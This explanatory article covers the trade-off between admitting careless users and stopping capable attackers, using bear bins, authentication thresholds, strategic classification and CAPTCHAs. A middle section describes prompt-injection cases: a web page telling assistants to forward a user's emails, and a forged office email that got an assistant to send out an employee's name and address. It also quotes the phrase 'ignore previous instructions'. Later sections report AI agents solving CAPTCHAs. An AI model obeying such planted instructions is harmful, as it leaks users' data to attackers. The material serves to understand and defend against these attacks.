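# Designing Systems That Admit Careless Users and Keep Out Capable Adversaries

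## Careless users, capable adversaries and the overlap between them

Many systems have to let some people or requests through and keep others out, using whatever evidence they can observe, such as a password, the wording of an email or the way a hand works a latch. The overlap problem arises when some legitimate users look no better on that evidence than some attackers, so no rule can separate the two groups completely. A rule strict enough to stop every attacker also shuts out some legitimate users, and relaxing it to admit hurried and forgetful people lets some attackers in.

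A much-repeated example comes from Yosemite National Park in California. In the 1980s, according to Bruce Schneier's *Human/Bear Security Trade-Off* (2006), bears wandered into the campgrounds and broke into the rubbish bins, endangering both themselves and people. The Park Service began installing armoured bins that visitors opened by swinging a latch and lining up two parts of a handle, but visitors could not open them if the mechanism was too complex. Schneier reports that one ranger blamed a "considerable overlap between the intelligence of the smartest bears and the dumbest tourists".

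The remark's origin is uncertain, and it is probably best treated as folklore. One reader of the post had seen it only as a stock line in email signatures and could not trace it. Another found a 1995 web page that credited Richard Wabrek, apparently an engineering professor in Idaho. *Can People Really Be This Dense?*, a web column from the radio station 97.3 KKRC, attributes nearly the same words to a ranger at Yellowstone, a different park, replying to a visitor who wanted the bears trained to stand where guests could see them.

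It also puts the overlap in slightly the wrong place. Schneier himself wrote that people are smart but impatient, while bears are dumb but will work at a bin for hours. One of his readers estimated that a visitor will try for about ten seconds. Another pointed out that the bear stands to gain a meal, while the visitor gains very little because he can take the bag home or drop it beside the bin. A commenter writing as a member of the park service added that parks had tried combination locks, but within two days someone always jammed the lock open or failed to close it.

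Users and adversaries overlap in how well they perform on the test, which depends on effort and incentive as well as intelligence. Suppose a visitor has a 90 per cent chance of opening the latch on a bin before losing patience, while a bear has a 2 per cent chance on each attempt. If the bear makes a hundred independent attempts, its chance of getting in is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, so persistence nearly makes up for its lack of skill. A bear that learns from its failures will do better still.

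Better records exist for the portable food canisters that Yosemite requires backpackers to carry. *Not bear- or idiot-proof* (Skurka, 2018) reviews a spreadsheet of 199 incidents between July 2012 and July 2017 in which bears went after backpackers' food. In at least ten of them the owner had not locked the canister; one party had fastened only one of three clasps. At least thirty canisters disappeared because a bear rolled them away in the night, most often along Snow Creek, where they ended up in the water or over a cliff. Park officials attributed the trouble there to one bear. The strongest adversary in the park had stopped trying to open the lid and moved the whole canister instead. Few canisters broke when people used them properly, and most of those that did had fallen off a cliff first. The spreadsheet cannot give a failure rate, because hardly anyone reports a canister that held,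 but it does suggest how far users can outnumber adversaries. The Natural History Museum in London puts Yosemite's visitors at up to five million a year and its black bears at between 300 and 500.

### The terms

A careless user is a legitimate person who is hurried, forgetful, untrained or vague, such as someone back from holiday who types an old password three times. "Careless" describes behaviour at a given moment, not intelligence. A capable adversary is an attacker with skill, patience, tools and the freedom to try again, such as a fraudster who keeps ringing a bank's helpline until one clerk agrees to reset an account.

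A system makes a false rejection when it turns away a legitimate user or a harmless request, as when a bank blocks a customer's card on the first day of a trip abroad. It makes a false acceptance when it lets through an attacker or a harmful request, as when a receptionist lets a thief in a courier's jacket go up to the offices. A system that scores each request and accepts everything above a threshold can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, but it needs better evidence to reduce both at once.

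False rejections can also help the adversary. A visitor who cannot open the bin may leave the bag on the ground, where a bear can get the food without having to open the latch.

### Who decides, and about what

Like a login page or a CAPTCHA (an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs), the bin admits some users and keeps out others. One of Schneier's readers compared the bin to a CAPTCHA in 2006, having just warned an acquaintance that a CAPTCHA too hard for a computer would also defeat some people. In all these cases, careless users and adversaries face the same test, and the designer's main choice is what to test for.

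Phishing means deceiving a person into giving an attacker access, credentials or money. A hurried employee, rather than a lid, has to tell users from attackers, dozens of times a day, between other tasks. Genuine and forged messages overlap because forgers copy the look of genuine requests. An organisation's own habits can increase this overlap. If the IT department regularly rings staff to ask for their passwords, an employee who gets such a call from a stranger has little way to tell whether it is genuine, and a policy of hanging up would also cut off real colleagues.

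An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on instructions in ordinary language, has to determine which instructions to follow. The user's request may be vague, and an attacker may have planted a precise instruction in a document that the agent reads while working on it. An agent that has correctly identified its user can still follow the attacker's instruction, because the user's identity does not establish whether a given sentence belongs to the user's task.

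### Why blaming the user fails

Research on careless users is much older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for secure computing. One of them, fail-safe defaults, means that a system refuses access unless somebody has granted it. Another, psychological acceptability, means that the interface is easy enough for people to routinely apply the protection correctly, and that the mechanisms match the user's own idea of what needs protecting. The two principles conflict whenever a legitimate user makes a mistake.

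A laboratory test showed how badly a well-made program could fail on psychological acceptability. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) gave twelve experienced email users ninety minutes with PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting and signing email that had a good interface by ordinary standards. Each participant played the coordinator of a political campaign and had to send a secret itinerary to five colleagues. PGP gives each user a public key, which others use to encrypt messages to that person, and a private key, which decrypts them. Participants therefore needed the public keys of all five colleagues.

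Although no attacker took part, only a third of the twelve participants sent a correctly signed and encrypted message in the time allowed. Of the eleven who worked out how to encrypt, seven used their own public key, which left their colleagues unable to read the message. Three people sent the secret unencrypted. Two of them noticed at once, and the third seemed to believe that the program had encrypted it automatically. The sample is too small for the exact proportions to mean much. But all the participants had been to college, some had graduate degrees, and they had an hour and a half, so neither stupidity nor haste explains the result very well.

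Whitten and Tygar defined security software as usable if the people expected to use it reliably learn which security tasks they have to do, can work out how to do them, do not make dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough to keep using it. They also listed properties that make security harder to design for than tasks such as word processing, and two of these come close to describing the careless user and the capable adversary. The first is that people sit down to send email, with security as a secondary goal at best, and will put off learning about it or give up on it if it annoys them. The second is that an attacker needs only one error anywhere in the system.

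In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) disputed the view that users are the weak point and need firmer rules. They collected 139 questionnaires about passwords, roughly half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction firm. Half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down. The other half left the question blank, so the true share may well have been higher. Employees traced the habit to the rules. For example, one said he had to write his password down because the company made him change it every month. Others coped by numbering their passwords in sequence or by choosing words that a cracking program would guess in seconds.

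Adams and Sasse described the result as a vicious circle. Security staff see people evading the rules, conclude that users are inherently insecure and bring in stricter rules. These take more effort to follow, so people evade them more. At the construction firm, where security was poor and the threats were easy to see, people took exemplary care of their own passwords, which suggests that carelessness is not a fixed trait.

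The study is limited because it relied on self-reports and did not measure break-ins. Not every rule-breaker was a victim of bad design, either. One man cheerfully admitted to using colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that any blame would fall on them. Still, the finding matters for the overlap problem because adjusting a rule can change the two groups it is meant to separate. A demand aimed at attackers can increase the overlap by making honest users behave in ways that help attackers.

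### Language models, agents and planted instructions

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text to follow it. Its developers train it on very large amounts of writing, then train it further to answer questions and carry out requests. ChatGPT began as a language model that people used through a chat window. An agent is a language model that can also act, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a program that runs code.

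An agent receives text from several sources. The developer who builds a product on the model writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. A shop's system prompt, for example, might limit the model to discussing orders and refunds. The user's messages follow. Whenever the agent uses a tool, it also receives the result as text, called tool output, such as the contents of a web page, the body of an email or an error message from a program.

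OpenAI uses vacation research as its beginner's example. The user asks for a quiet hotel by the sea. The model writes a search request, the surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model reads them and produces its next step. If one of the pages contains an instruction for AI assistants to forward the user's recent emails to a certain address, that instruction is a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines the term as instructions placed in external content to make a model do something the user did not ask for. The user may never see the instruction, because an attacker can make the text invisible to people but still readable by the machine, according to a Fortune (2025) report on AI browsers.

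In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and fries, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The worker would refuse, knowing who is speaking and what the job allows. A language model takes in trusted commands and untrusted material through one channel, and Schneier and Raghavan say they do not know whether anyone can build such a model that is immune to prompt injection.

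OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, although a company can count only the attacks it has found. Successful attacks have become subtler. In 2025 outside researchers reported an attack disguised as a routine office email about restructuring materials. Among ordinary action items, the email stated that the reader's AI assistant had full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles and should submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". The attack succeeded half the time in testing.

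In that test, the user had asked the assistant to research the day's emails and to check every source that might have information about a new-employee process. The request was so broad that following the directions in the attacker's email could pass for diligence. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* warns users that an instruction such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for hidden content to mislead an agent. Careless users and adversaries merely resemble each other when the system is a bin or a login, but with agents, a careless user's vague request also makes an adversary's instructions harder to spot. The stakes also rise as agents gain more powers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) notes that wider access to tools and outside data exposes an agent to far more than any single user's prompt.

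Developers respond in part by training models to rank their sources in an instruction hierarchy. In OpenAI's version, the developer's messages take precedence over the user's, and tool outputs rank below both. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* therefore tells developers never to put untrusted text in developer messages, since that would give an attacker the highest degree of control. But people often want an agent to follow instructions in what it reads. A tenant may ask an agent to do whatever the landlord's email says about the meter reading. If the agent ignored all instructions in emails, the forged one about restructuring would fail, but the agent also wouldn't send in the meter reading.

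## What a threshold can and cannot do

The designer of a system that scores applicants or requests can set the threshold anywhere between accepting all of them and accepting none. The designer can work out the errors each setting would produce with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty.

### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose a login system scores each attempt by how closely the typing rhythm, device and location match the account owner's. Legitimate users' scores vary, since the same person scores lower when typing one-handed on a train than at a desk, and attackers' scores vary too. Assume both sets of scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 2 for legitimate users and 0 for attackers. The system accepts anyone who scores above a threshold, t.

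With t = 1, halfway between the means, a legitimate user fails by scoring more than one standard deviation below the legitimate average, and an attacker passes by scoring more than one standard deviation above the attacker average. Each happens 15.9 per cent of the time. In general, the false rejection rate is Φ(t − 2) and the false acceptance rate is 1 − Φ(t), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Raising t always increases false rejections and reduces false acceptances.

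| Threshold t | Criterion c | Legitimate users rejected, one try | Attackers accepted, one try | Attackers accepted within ten independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2.3% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 82% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 2.3% | 21% |
| 2.57 | 1.57 | 71% | 0.5% | 5% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of legitimate users accepted against the share of attackers accepted, with one point for each threshold. It runs from the corner where the system accepts nobody to the corner where it accepts everybody. Changing the threshold only moves the system along this curve. Bringing the curve closer to the point where every legitimate user gets in and no attacker does requires a better test. A test that does no better than chance produces a straight diagonal line.

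H is the share of legitimate users accepted, F is the share of attackers accepted, and z(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p below it. Discriminability, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures the quality of the test, and the criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures where the threshold is set. At a threshold of 1, z(H) is 1 and z(F) is −1, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. At a threshold of 2.57, they are −0.57 and −2.57, so d′ is still 2 but c is 1.57, the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the means. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) apply the same formulas to language models' refusals in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*.

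Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, 2024) note that the decision maker largely controls the criterion, whereas discriminability depends on things such as the quality of the evidence. An administrator who reports that a new setting has halved successful attacks may have changed only the criterion. To find out, the administrator also has to count the legitimate users the setting turned away.

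The equal standard deviations are a simplification. If attackers' scores had a standard deviation of 2, an attacker would be more than four times as likely as a legitimate user to score above 5, so an unusually high score would be a reason to reject.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who has a 15.9 per cent chance on each of ten independent tries gets in with probability 1 − 0.841¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. To reduce this overall probability to 5 per cent, the system has to cut the chance on each try to about 0.5 per cent. That takes a threshold near 2.57, which turns away about 71 per cent of legitimate users on their first try.

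Legitimate users can try again too. NIST, the US standards agency, explains in its 2025 authentication guidelines that operators of fingerprint and face recognition usually set strict thresholds because a rejected user can often try again or use another method. If every legitimate user in the example made up to ten independent tries at a threshold of 2.57, only 3.5 per cent would still be rejected. Both errors would then be well below the original 15.9 per cent, because ten independent scores carry more information than one. A system that averaged all ten scores, instead of using the best one, could return to a threshold of 1 and keep both errors below 0.1 per cent.

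Careless users do not make ten tries. If they give up after three, a threshold of 2.57 shuts out 37 per cent of them, while the attacker carries on to ten. If the system instead stops everyone after three tries, it can lower the threshold to 2.12, still hold an attacker's chance of getting in to 5 per cent, and shut out only 16 per cent of legitimate users. The cap does not affect these users, since they would have stopped at three anyway.

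All these figures assume that each try is independent of the others, but a cut on a fingertip or a forgotten password spoils every try that day. Suppose half the variance in scores comes from something fixed for each person and half is new each time. At a threshold of 1, ten tries admit 54 per cent of attackers instead of 82 per cent. At a threshold of 2.57, ten tries leave 26 per cent of legitimate users locked out instead of 3.5 per cent, because the same people keep failing.

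An AI agent's results on repeated attempts can cluster strongly by task. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, gave each model eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, a model called Sol fully passed eight tasks every time and five tasks never. Its chance of passing a task on both of two attempts was 44 per cent. At that rate, if all the tasks had been equally hard for Sol, it would be expected to pass about one task all eight times and fail practically none all eight times.

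Differences between targets also slow down an attacker who tries many of them. Suppose the chance that a single guess opens an account varies from one account to another, spread evenly between 0 and 1. After ten guesses at each account, 9 per cent would still be closed, compared with only 0.1 per cent if every account had a 50 per cent chance. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that when a language model attempts a set of test problems and enough of them have success rates close to zero, the overall failure rate falls only as a power of the number of tries, even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially. By the same reasoning, an attacker would open the weak accounts quickly and then make slow progress against the rest.

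An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to get in. The threshold of 2.57 was meant to limit the chance of any success in ten tries to 5 per cent. If the attacker's chance grows by half after each failure, that figure rises to 46 per cent.

### Base rates and the price of each error

The best threshold depends on how common attackers are and how much each error costs. Let q be the share of applicants who are attackers, A the cost of a false acceptance and R the cost of a false rejection. Adapted to this case, the formula that Maniscalco and colleagues give for the cheapest criterion is:

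c = [ln(q / (1 − q)) + ln(A / R)] / d′

At that point, accepting an applicant who scores exactly at the threshold has the same expected loss as rejecting them. In the worked example, t is c + 1.

Suppose one applicant in a thousand is an attacker. If a break-in and a false rejection are equally harmful, the threshold that minimises expected harm is −2.45. It lets in 99 per cent of attackers, because stopping more of them would mean rejecting too many legitimate users. If a break-in is a thousand times as harmful as a false rejection, the best threshold rises to 1. At ten thousand times, it is 2.15, and the system rejects 56 per cent of legitimate users. The threshold of 2.57 is best only if a break-in is about 23,000 times as harmful as a false rejection. The formula covers a single try, so a designer who allows retries has to use the error rates for the whole series. The share of attackers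 is also hard to know, partly because attackers choose their targets by weighing gain against effort. The security researcher Cormac Herley has modelled this choice.

Because attackers are rare, most of the people rejected are also legitimate users. If 100 of 100,000 applicants are attackers, a threshold of 1 rejects 84 attackers and about 15,850 legitimate users, who make up more than 99 per cent of those rejected. Doubling d′ to 4 and placing the threshold halfway between the new means would reduce false rejections to about 2,270, but legitimate users would still make up 96 per cent of those rejected.

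Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for software that watches a network for break-ins. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, about twenty of them produced by two intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that when attacks are this rare, the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. His figures were assumptions, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values.

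He also expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms, which attackers could exploit. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait before responding, as a middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them.

Welfare agencies have made this kind of error on a large scale. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used an automated system to flag high-risk housing benefit claims. Two-thirds of the claims it flagged over three years were legitimate, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), from the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, describes a similar case. In December 2020 California's employment department hired a consultant to screen nearly ten million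 unemployment claims. The consultant flagged 1.1 million, and the department stopped payments on those claims without warning.

At least 600,000 of those claims were legitimate, and the claimants went several weeks without payments. The other half million were not necessarily fraudulent. The office notes that honest claimants may fail to confirm their identity because they have used up their benefits or given up in frustration. It estimates that probably under 1 per cent of claims in the regular state programme are fraudulent. Fraud was much more common in the temporary federal programmes during the pandemic, so that estimate cannot apply to all the claims the consultant screened.

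### Attackers who adapt

A fixed bell curve poorly describes an attacker who knows there is a test. NIST requires biometric systems to match the wrong person no more than once in 10,000 comparisons, and recommends that they reject the right person less than 5 per cent of the time. A system exactly at those limits would have a d′ of about 5.4. But the limit on false matches applies to "zero-effort" impostors, who simply present their own face or finger. For impostors who bring a photograph, mask or artificial finger, NIST recommends tests showing that fewer than 7 per cent get through. At that limit, the same device with the same threshold and 5 per cent rejection rate would have a d′ of only about 3.1.

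Strategic classification is the study of decision rules that people can respond to by changing the information the rule uses. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) examines who is made worse off when an institution defends itself against gaming. In the paper's model, each person has features, such as the entries on a loan application, and a true label, such as whether they would repay. The institution publishes its rule. Each person can then alter their features at a cost, and does so if it gets them accepted and the cost is no more than the value of acceptance, which the model sets at 1 for everyone. Altering the features doesn't change the true label, and the institution wants its decisions to match the labels after everyone has responded.

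One model ranks people by outcome likelihood, the probability that someone with given features is qualified. Moving up this scale costs more the further one goes, moving down is free, and everyone faces the same costs. Under these assumptions, for any rule, some threshold on outcome likelihood works equally well. If nobody gamed the rule, the most accurate threshold would be 0.5.

Now suppose that moving up costs 4 per unit of likelihood, so that people will rise by at most 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, everyone who starts at 0.25 or above gets in. The institution can prevent this by raising the threshold to 0.75. Only those who start at 0.5 or above will then move up to it, so the institution accepts exactly the people it wanted. But someone who starts at 0.6, and previously got in for nothing, now has to spend 0.6, more than half of what acceptance is worth, to look better than they are.

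Milli and colleagues define the social burden as the average minimum cost that truly qualified people would have to incur to be accepted, whether or not they incur it. If outcome likelihoods are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 improves accuracy from 69 to 75 per cent and increases the social burden from 0.17 to 0.56. In general, a higher threshold never lowers the cost of acceptance for anyone, and they prove that any gain in accuracy over the 0.5 threshold increases the burden on qualified people. They recommend choosing a threshold between the two extremes. An aid agency after a disaster, for instance, loses scarce supplies to people who game its rule, but the people who most need help may be the least able to meet a higher threshold.

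The burden also falls unevenly. If the same change is twice as hard for one group as for another, the gap between their burdens widens as the threshold rises. In a sample of about 300,000 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Raising the threshold to deter gaming would therefore burden creditworthy black applicants more.

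### How well the model fits security

The assumption that gaming leaves the label unchanged fits security better than lending. An attacker who imitates a customer's typing is still an attacker, while a borrower who pays off debts to improve a score may become a safer borrower.

The assumption that everyone has the same cost function fits this problem badly. A high enough threshold can separate qualified people from unqualified ones because both face the same cost per unit and the qualified always have less far to go. But an attacker with good tools may face a far lower cost than a careless user. If the cost to attackers in the example is 2 per unit instead of 4, one who starts just below 0.5 can climb almost to 1, so the threshold has to be 1 to keep him out. Legitimate users can still rise by only 0.25, so those who start between 0.5 and 0.75 can no longer reach the threshold.

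Fixing the value of acceptance at 1 hides a similar imbalance, since a thief who wants to empty an account may gain more from acceptance than a customer who wants to check a balance. Costs also change over time, as when an attacker builds a tool for one target and reuses it on the next thousand. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, criticise existing models for treating these costs as fixed when they depend on the institution's past decisions.

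The model also assumes that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. Milli and colleagues themselves doubt this, citing romance authors who swapped tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. Attackers can learn an unpublished rule by probing it, but careless users may never learn a rule even when it is published. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) includes such users in a model of lending, where a very strict institution rejects good applicants who do nothing in response to its rule. This objection does not affect the definition of social burden, which measures the effort or money people would need to be accepted, whether or not they respond well.

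An institution could try to make its rule harder to game by choosing at random between two rules. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) shows that people who can satisfy either rule but not both must then pick one, which reduces their chance of acceptance from 1 to ½. Honest people who satisfy only one of the rules also have a chance of ½. If the system chooses again at random on every try, an attacker with ten tries gets in 99.9 per cent of the time.

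In Milli and colleagues' model, the institution can adjust only its rule, but real institutions can also check claims and punish lies. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds both. In its example, an applicant can reach the threshold by earning a credential, which lowers their payoff by 0.6, or by lying about assets, which lowers it by 0.2. Being accepted is worth 1 and being caught is worth −1, so a caught liar is 2 worse off than a successful one. If the institution catches 5 per cent of lies, lying lowers the expected payoff by 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 once the risk of being caught is included, so the applicant lies. If it catches 40 per cent, the reduction is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

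An attacker has no credential to earn, and one who works from abroad through disposable accounts has little to fear from being caught. If losing access is the only penalty, the institution must, by the same arithmetic, catch 80 per cent of lies before attacking stops being worthwhile. More checking also means more false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that society does best with just enough checking to deter lying. An institution that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, whereas a planner who counts that harm prefers lighter penalties and more checks.

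### Four levers

A designer who wants fewer errors of both kinds has to increase the separation between the two groups. Adding a second, independent test as good as the first raises d′ in the worked example from 2 to 2.83 and cuts both errors from 15.9 to 7.9 per cent. Better technology can also increase the separation. NIST has tightened its limit on false matches from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, a change that *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, published by Biometric Update, attributes partly to improvements in the technology. For a system that still recognised 95 per cent of legitimate users, the change would correspond to a rise in d′ from 4.7 to 5.4. A gain measured in testing applies only to attackers like those in the test, and a second check adds very little if the same stolen phone can pass both.

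Limiting or slowing attempts exploits a different weakness, the attacker's need for many tries. NIST allows a biometric system five consecutive failures, or ten if it can detect fakes, and then requires a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further try. The delay is a nuisance to a user with wet hands but a serious obstacle to someone planning thousands of attempts. For most other methods, NIST's default limit is 100 consecutive failures per account. A hundred different guesses at a six-digit code have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a lower limit would send more legitimate users through account recovery.

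An attacker can get around a limit on attempts per account by trying once on each of a thousand accounts. At the threshold of 2.57, this would open about five of them. He can also use the limit to lock an owner out by failing on purpose, so NIST suggests techniques to make this less likely.

Designers can reduce the harm done by the errors that remain. California's employment department could have given flagged claimants 30 days' notice to prove their identity before it stopped their payments, as the Legislative Analyst's Office suggested. The consultant would have flagged the same people, but many would have lost an afternoon instead of several weeks' income. A bank can limit the harm from false acceptances by holding large transfers for a day so that the account's owner has time to object. Reducing the harm from an error also changes the best threshold. If the delay makes a break-in as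 harmful as one thousand false rejections instead of ten thousand, the best threshold in the earlier example falls from 2.15 to 1, and the share of legitimate users turned away falls from 56 to 16 per cent.

The last option is to tolerate only mistakes that rarely help attackers. Lowering the threshold makes the system more lenient about every kind of mistake. Moving it from 1 to 0.9 admits another 2.3 per cent of legitimate users and another 2.5 per cent of attackers. Suppose that one slip, such as typing a password with caps lock on, causes 3 per cent of legitimate attempts to fail, and that accepting it would help only one attacker's guess in 100,000. Accepting that slip admits more legitimate users than lowering the threshold does, and almost no attackers. The designer has to keep measuring both figures, because attackers who learn which mistakes the system accepts can make them deliberately.

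## How CAPTCHAs test for an ability that attackers can acquire

A CAPTCHA is meant to separate people from programs by setting a task that only people can do. The name stands for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart, and Luis von Ahn and three colleagues set out the design in 2003. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) explain in *Dazed & Confused* that the design seemed useful even if a program could pass, because writing that program would mean progress on a hard problem in artificial intelligence.

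When programs learn to pass a CAPTCHA, the website loses its barrier against them. The test separates people from programs well (has a high d′) only while programs lack the ability it tests for, and programs improve each year while people stay much the same.

### What each kind of test measures

The earliest CAPTCHAs asked users to type a string of distorted letters that ordinary text-recognition software could not read. In 2007 von Ahn and others introduced reCAPTCHA, which used people's answers to label data for machine learning, so people who took the test also helped improve the technology that would defeat it. By 2014 programs could read the distorted letters with more than 99 per cent accuracy.

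Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009 and in 2012 moved from text to photographs from Street View. A grid of photographs tests whether the visitor can recognise a bus or a traffic light in a cluttered scene. Other companies set puzzles in which the user slides a piece into a gap or turns an object the right way up. These puzzles also require spatial reasoning and control of the pointer.

In 2014 Google put a checkbox before the picture test. When a user ticks it, Google assesses cookies, browsing history, browser settings and mouse movements, and shows pictures only if something looks suspicious. Agrawal, in *Guilty until proven human*, argues that such background scoring has only ever measured things like the reputation of a network address or the history of a browser's cookies, not whether the user is human. Some attackers have a good reputation and cookie history, and some legitimate users do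 not. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka et al., 2023) mentions anecdotal evidence that people who use Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations, face more CAPTCHAs and harder ones.

### How people have fared

In the same study, 1,400 paid online workers solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs of types that popular websites use. Searles and colleagues compared the workers' results with the best results that earlier papers had reported for programs.

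| Test | People: accuracy | People: time | Programs: accuracy | Programs: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 50–84% | 9–15.3 s | 99.8% | under 1 s |
| Image grid (reCAPTCHA) | 81% | 15–26 s | 85% | 17.5 s |
| Image grid (hCaptcha) | 71–81% | 18–32 s | 98% | 14.9 s |
| Slider puzzle (Geetest) | not available | 28–30 s | 96% | 5.3 s |
| Checkbox (reCAPTCHA) | 71–85% | 3.1–4.9 s | 100% | 1.4 s |

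Programs were more accurate than people wherever the table gives figures for both. That would make d′ negative, and passing the test would be slight evidence of being a program. But the human and machine figures come from different studies and different puzzles. The human figures for distorted text measure how often participants agreed with one another, and average agreement rises from 65 to 85 per cent if capitalization is ignored. The human figures for the checkbox are the shares of people whom Google let through without showing a picture.

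The campus study in *Dazed & Confused* found a higher human pass rate on image grids. For about 13 months in 2022 and 2023, the University of California, Irvine, ran reCAPTCHAv2 on a live page where students created accounts and recovered passwords. The more than 3,600 recorded users, who did not know they were in a study, passed 93 per cent of the image challenges. That was 12 points above the online workers' rate and 8 points above the programs' rate in the table, so the programs did better than the online workers but worse than the campus users.

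The students took 1.85 seconds on average when the checkbox was enough and 10.3 seconds when pictures followed. Searles and colleagues inferred this split by assuming that the fastest 80 per cent of sessions needed only the checkbox, because that was the checkbox-only share in Google's records. They estimate that people worldwide have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHAv2 and conclude that websites should stop using it.

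Accuracy also leaves out people who give up, so a website that counts only failed tests misses these false rejections. In the study of online workers, half of the main group believed they were testing forms for creating accounts, and saw each CAPTCHA only after pressing "submit". They took about 27 per cent longer on average than those who had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. In a follow-up, 174 of 574 participants quit despite being paid, and those filling in account forms were more than twice as likely to quit as the others.

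### How programs fare now

In May 2025 programs still did much worse than people on puzzles that require several steps. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 225 puzzles of 20 types. People solved 93.3 per cent, and the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40 per cent. Those rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.75.

Newer models soon solved some of these types most or all of the time. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 scored 100 per cent on a puzzle in which the user selects an animal, and 80 to 90 per cent on "Bingo", in which the user swaps two pictures to complete a line.

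*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) built 4,000 new test puzzles of the same 20 types. People solved 94.1 per cent, and three commercial models solved between 49.4 and 69.2 per cent. A small open model solved 11.4 per cent before training and 71.7 per cent after it, more than any of the commercial models. Training raised the score this much partly because the untrained model often failed to submit an answer, so its low score was weak evidence of whether it could identify the solution. *MirrorCAPTCHA* (2026), which weights puzzles by how often users are likely to meet them, also found that a small specially trained model beat the best commercial one.

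Retries gave the CaptchaArena model limited help because its remaining failures were concentrated in a few types of puzzle. At one stage of training, it solved 70.5 per cent of puzzles with a single try and 86 per cent within five tries.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten other kinds of CAPTCHA. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90 per cent when the page was uncluttered and only the answer counted. Its score fell to 79.2 per cent on pages with distracting content and to 62 per cent on harder versions of five of the tasks. The difference between the 40 per cent in Open CaptchaWorld and the 90 per cent in *HLL* does not measure a year's progress, because the two benchmarks use different puzzles and different software to connect the models to the browser. None of these benchmarks includes the strongest models of late 2026.

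Results on live websites can be much lower. Agrawal reports that when each tile in Google's image grids held a separate picture, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47 per cent of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56 per cent and GPT-5 23 per cent. None solved more than 2 per cent when one object spread across several tiles. According to Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, GPT-5 did worst because it reasoned for so long that the challenges timed out.

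### From the answer to the process

Even when programs can solve a CAPTCHA, a website can still check how a visitor reached the answer. Some of Song and colleagues' tests accepted a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags matched the way the puzzle was meant to be solved. On the eight kinds of puzzle that allowed this check, it cut Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate from 88 to 23.8 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 71.3 to 45 per cent. But the main results include no pass rate for people, so it is unclear how many hurried users the check would reject for a jerky drag.

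*Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compares 97 people with three commercial models acting as agents on 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology. Each model completed 50 runs. On two CAPTCHAs, people and agents were about equally accurate but clicked in different patterns. For example, they differed in how often they moved between the rows and columns of the grid.

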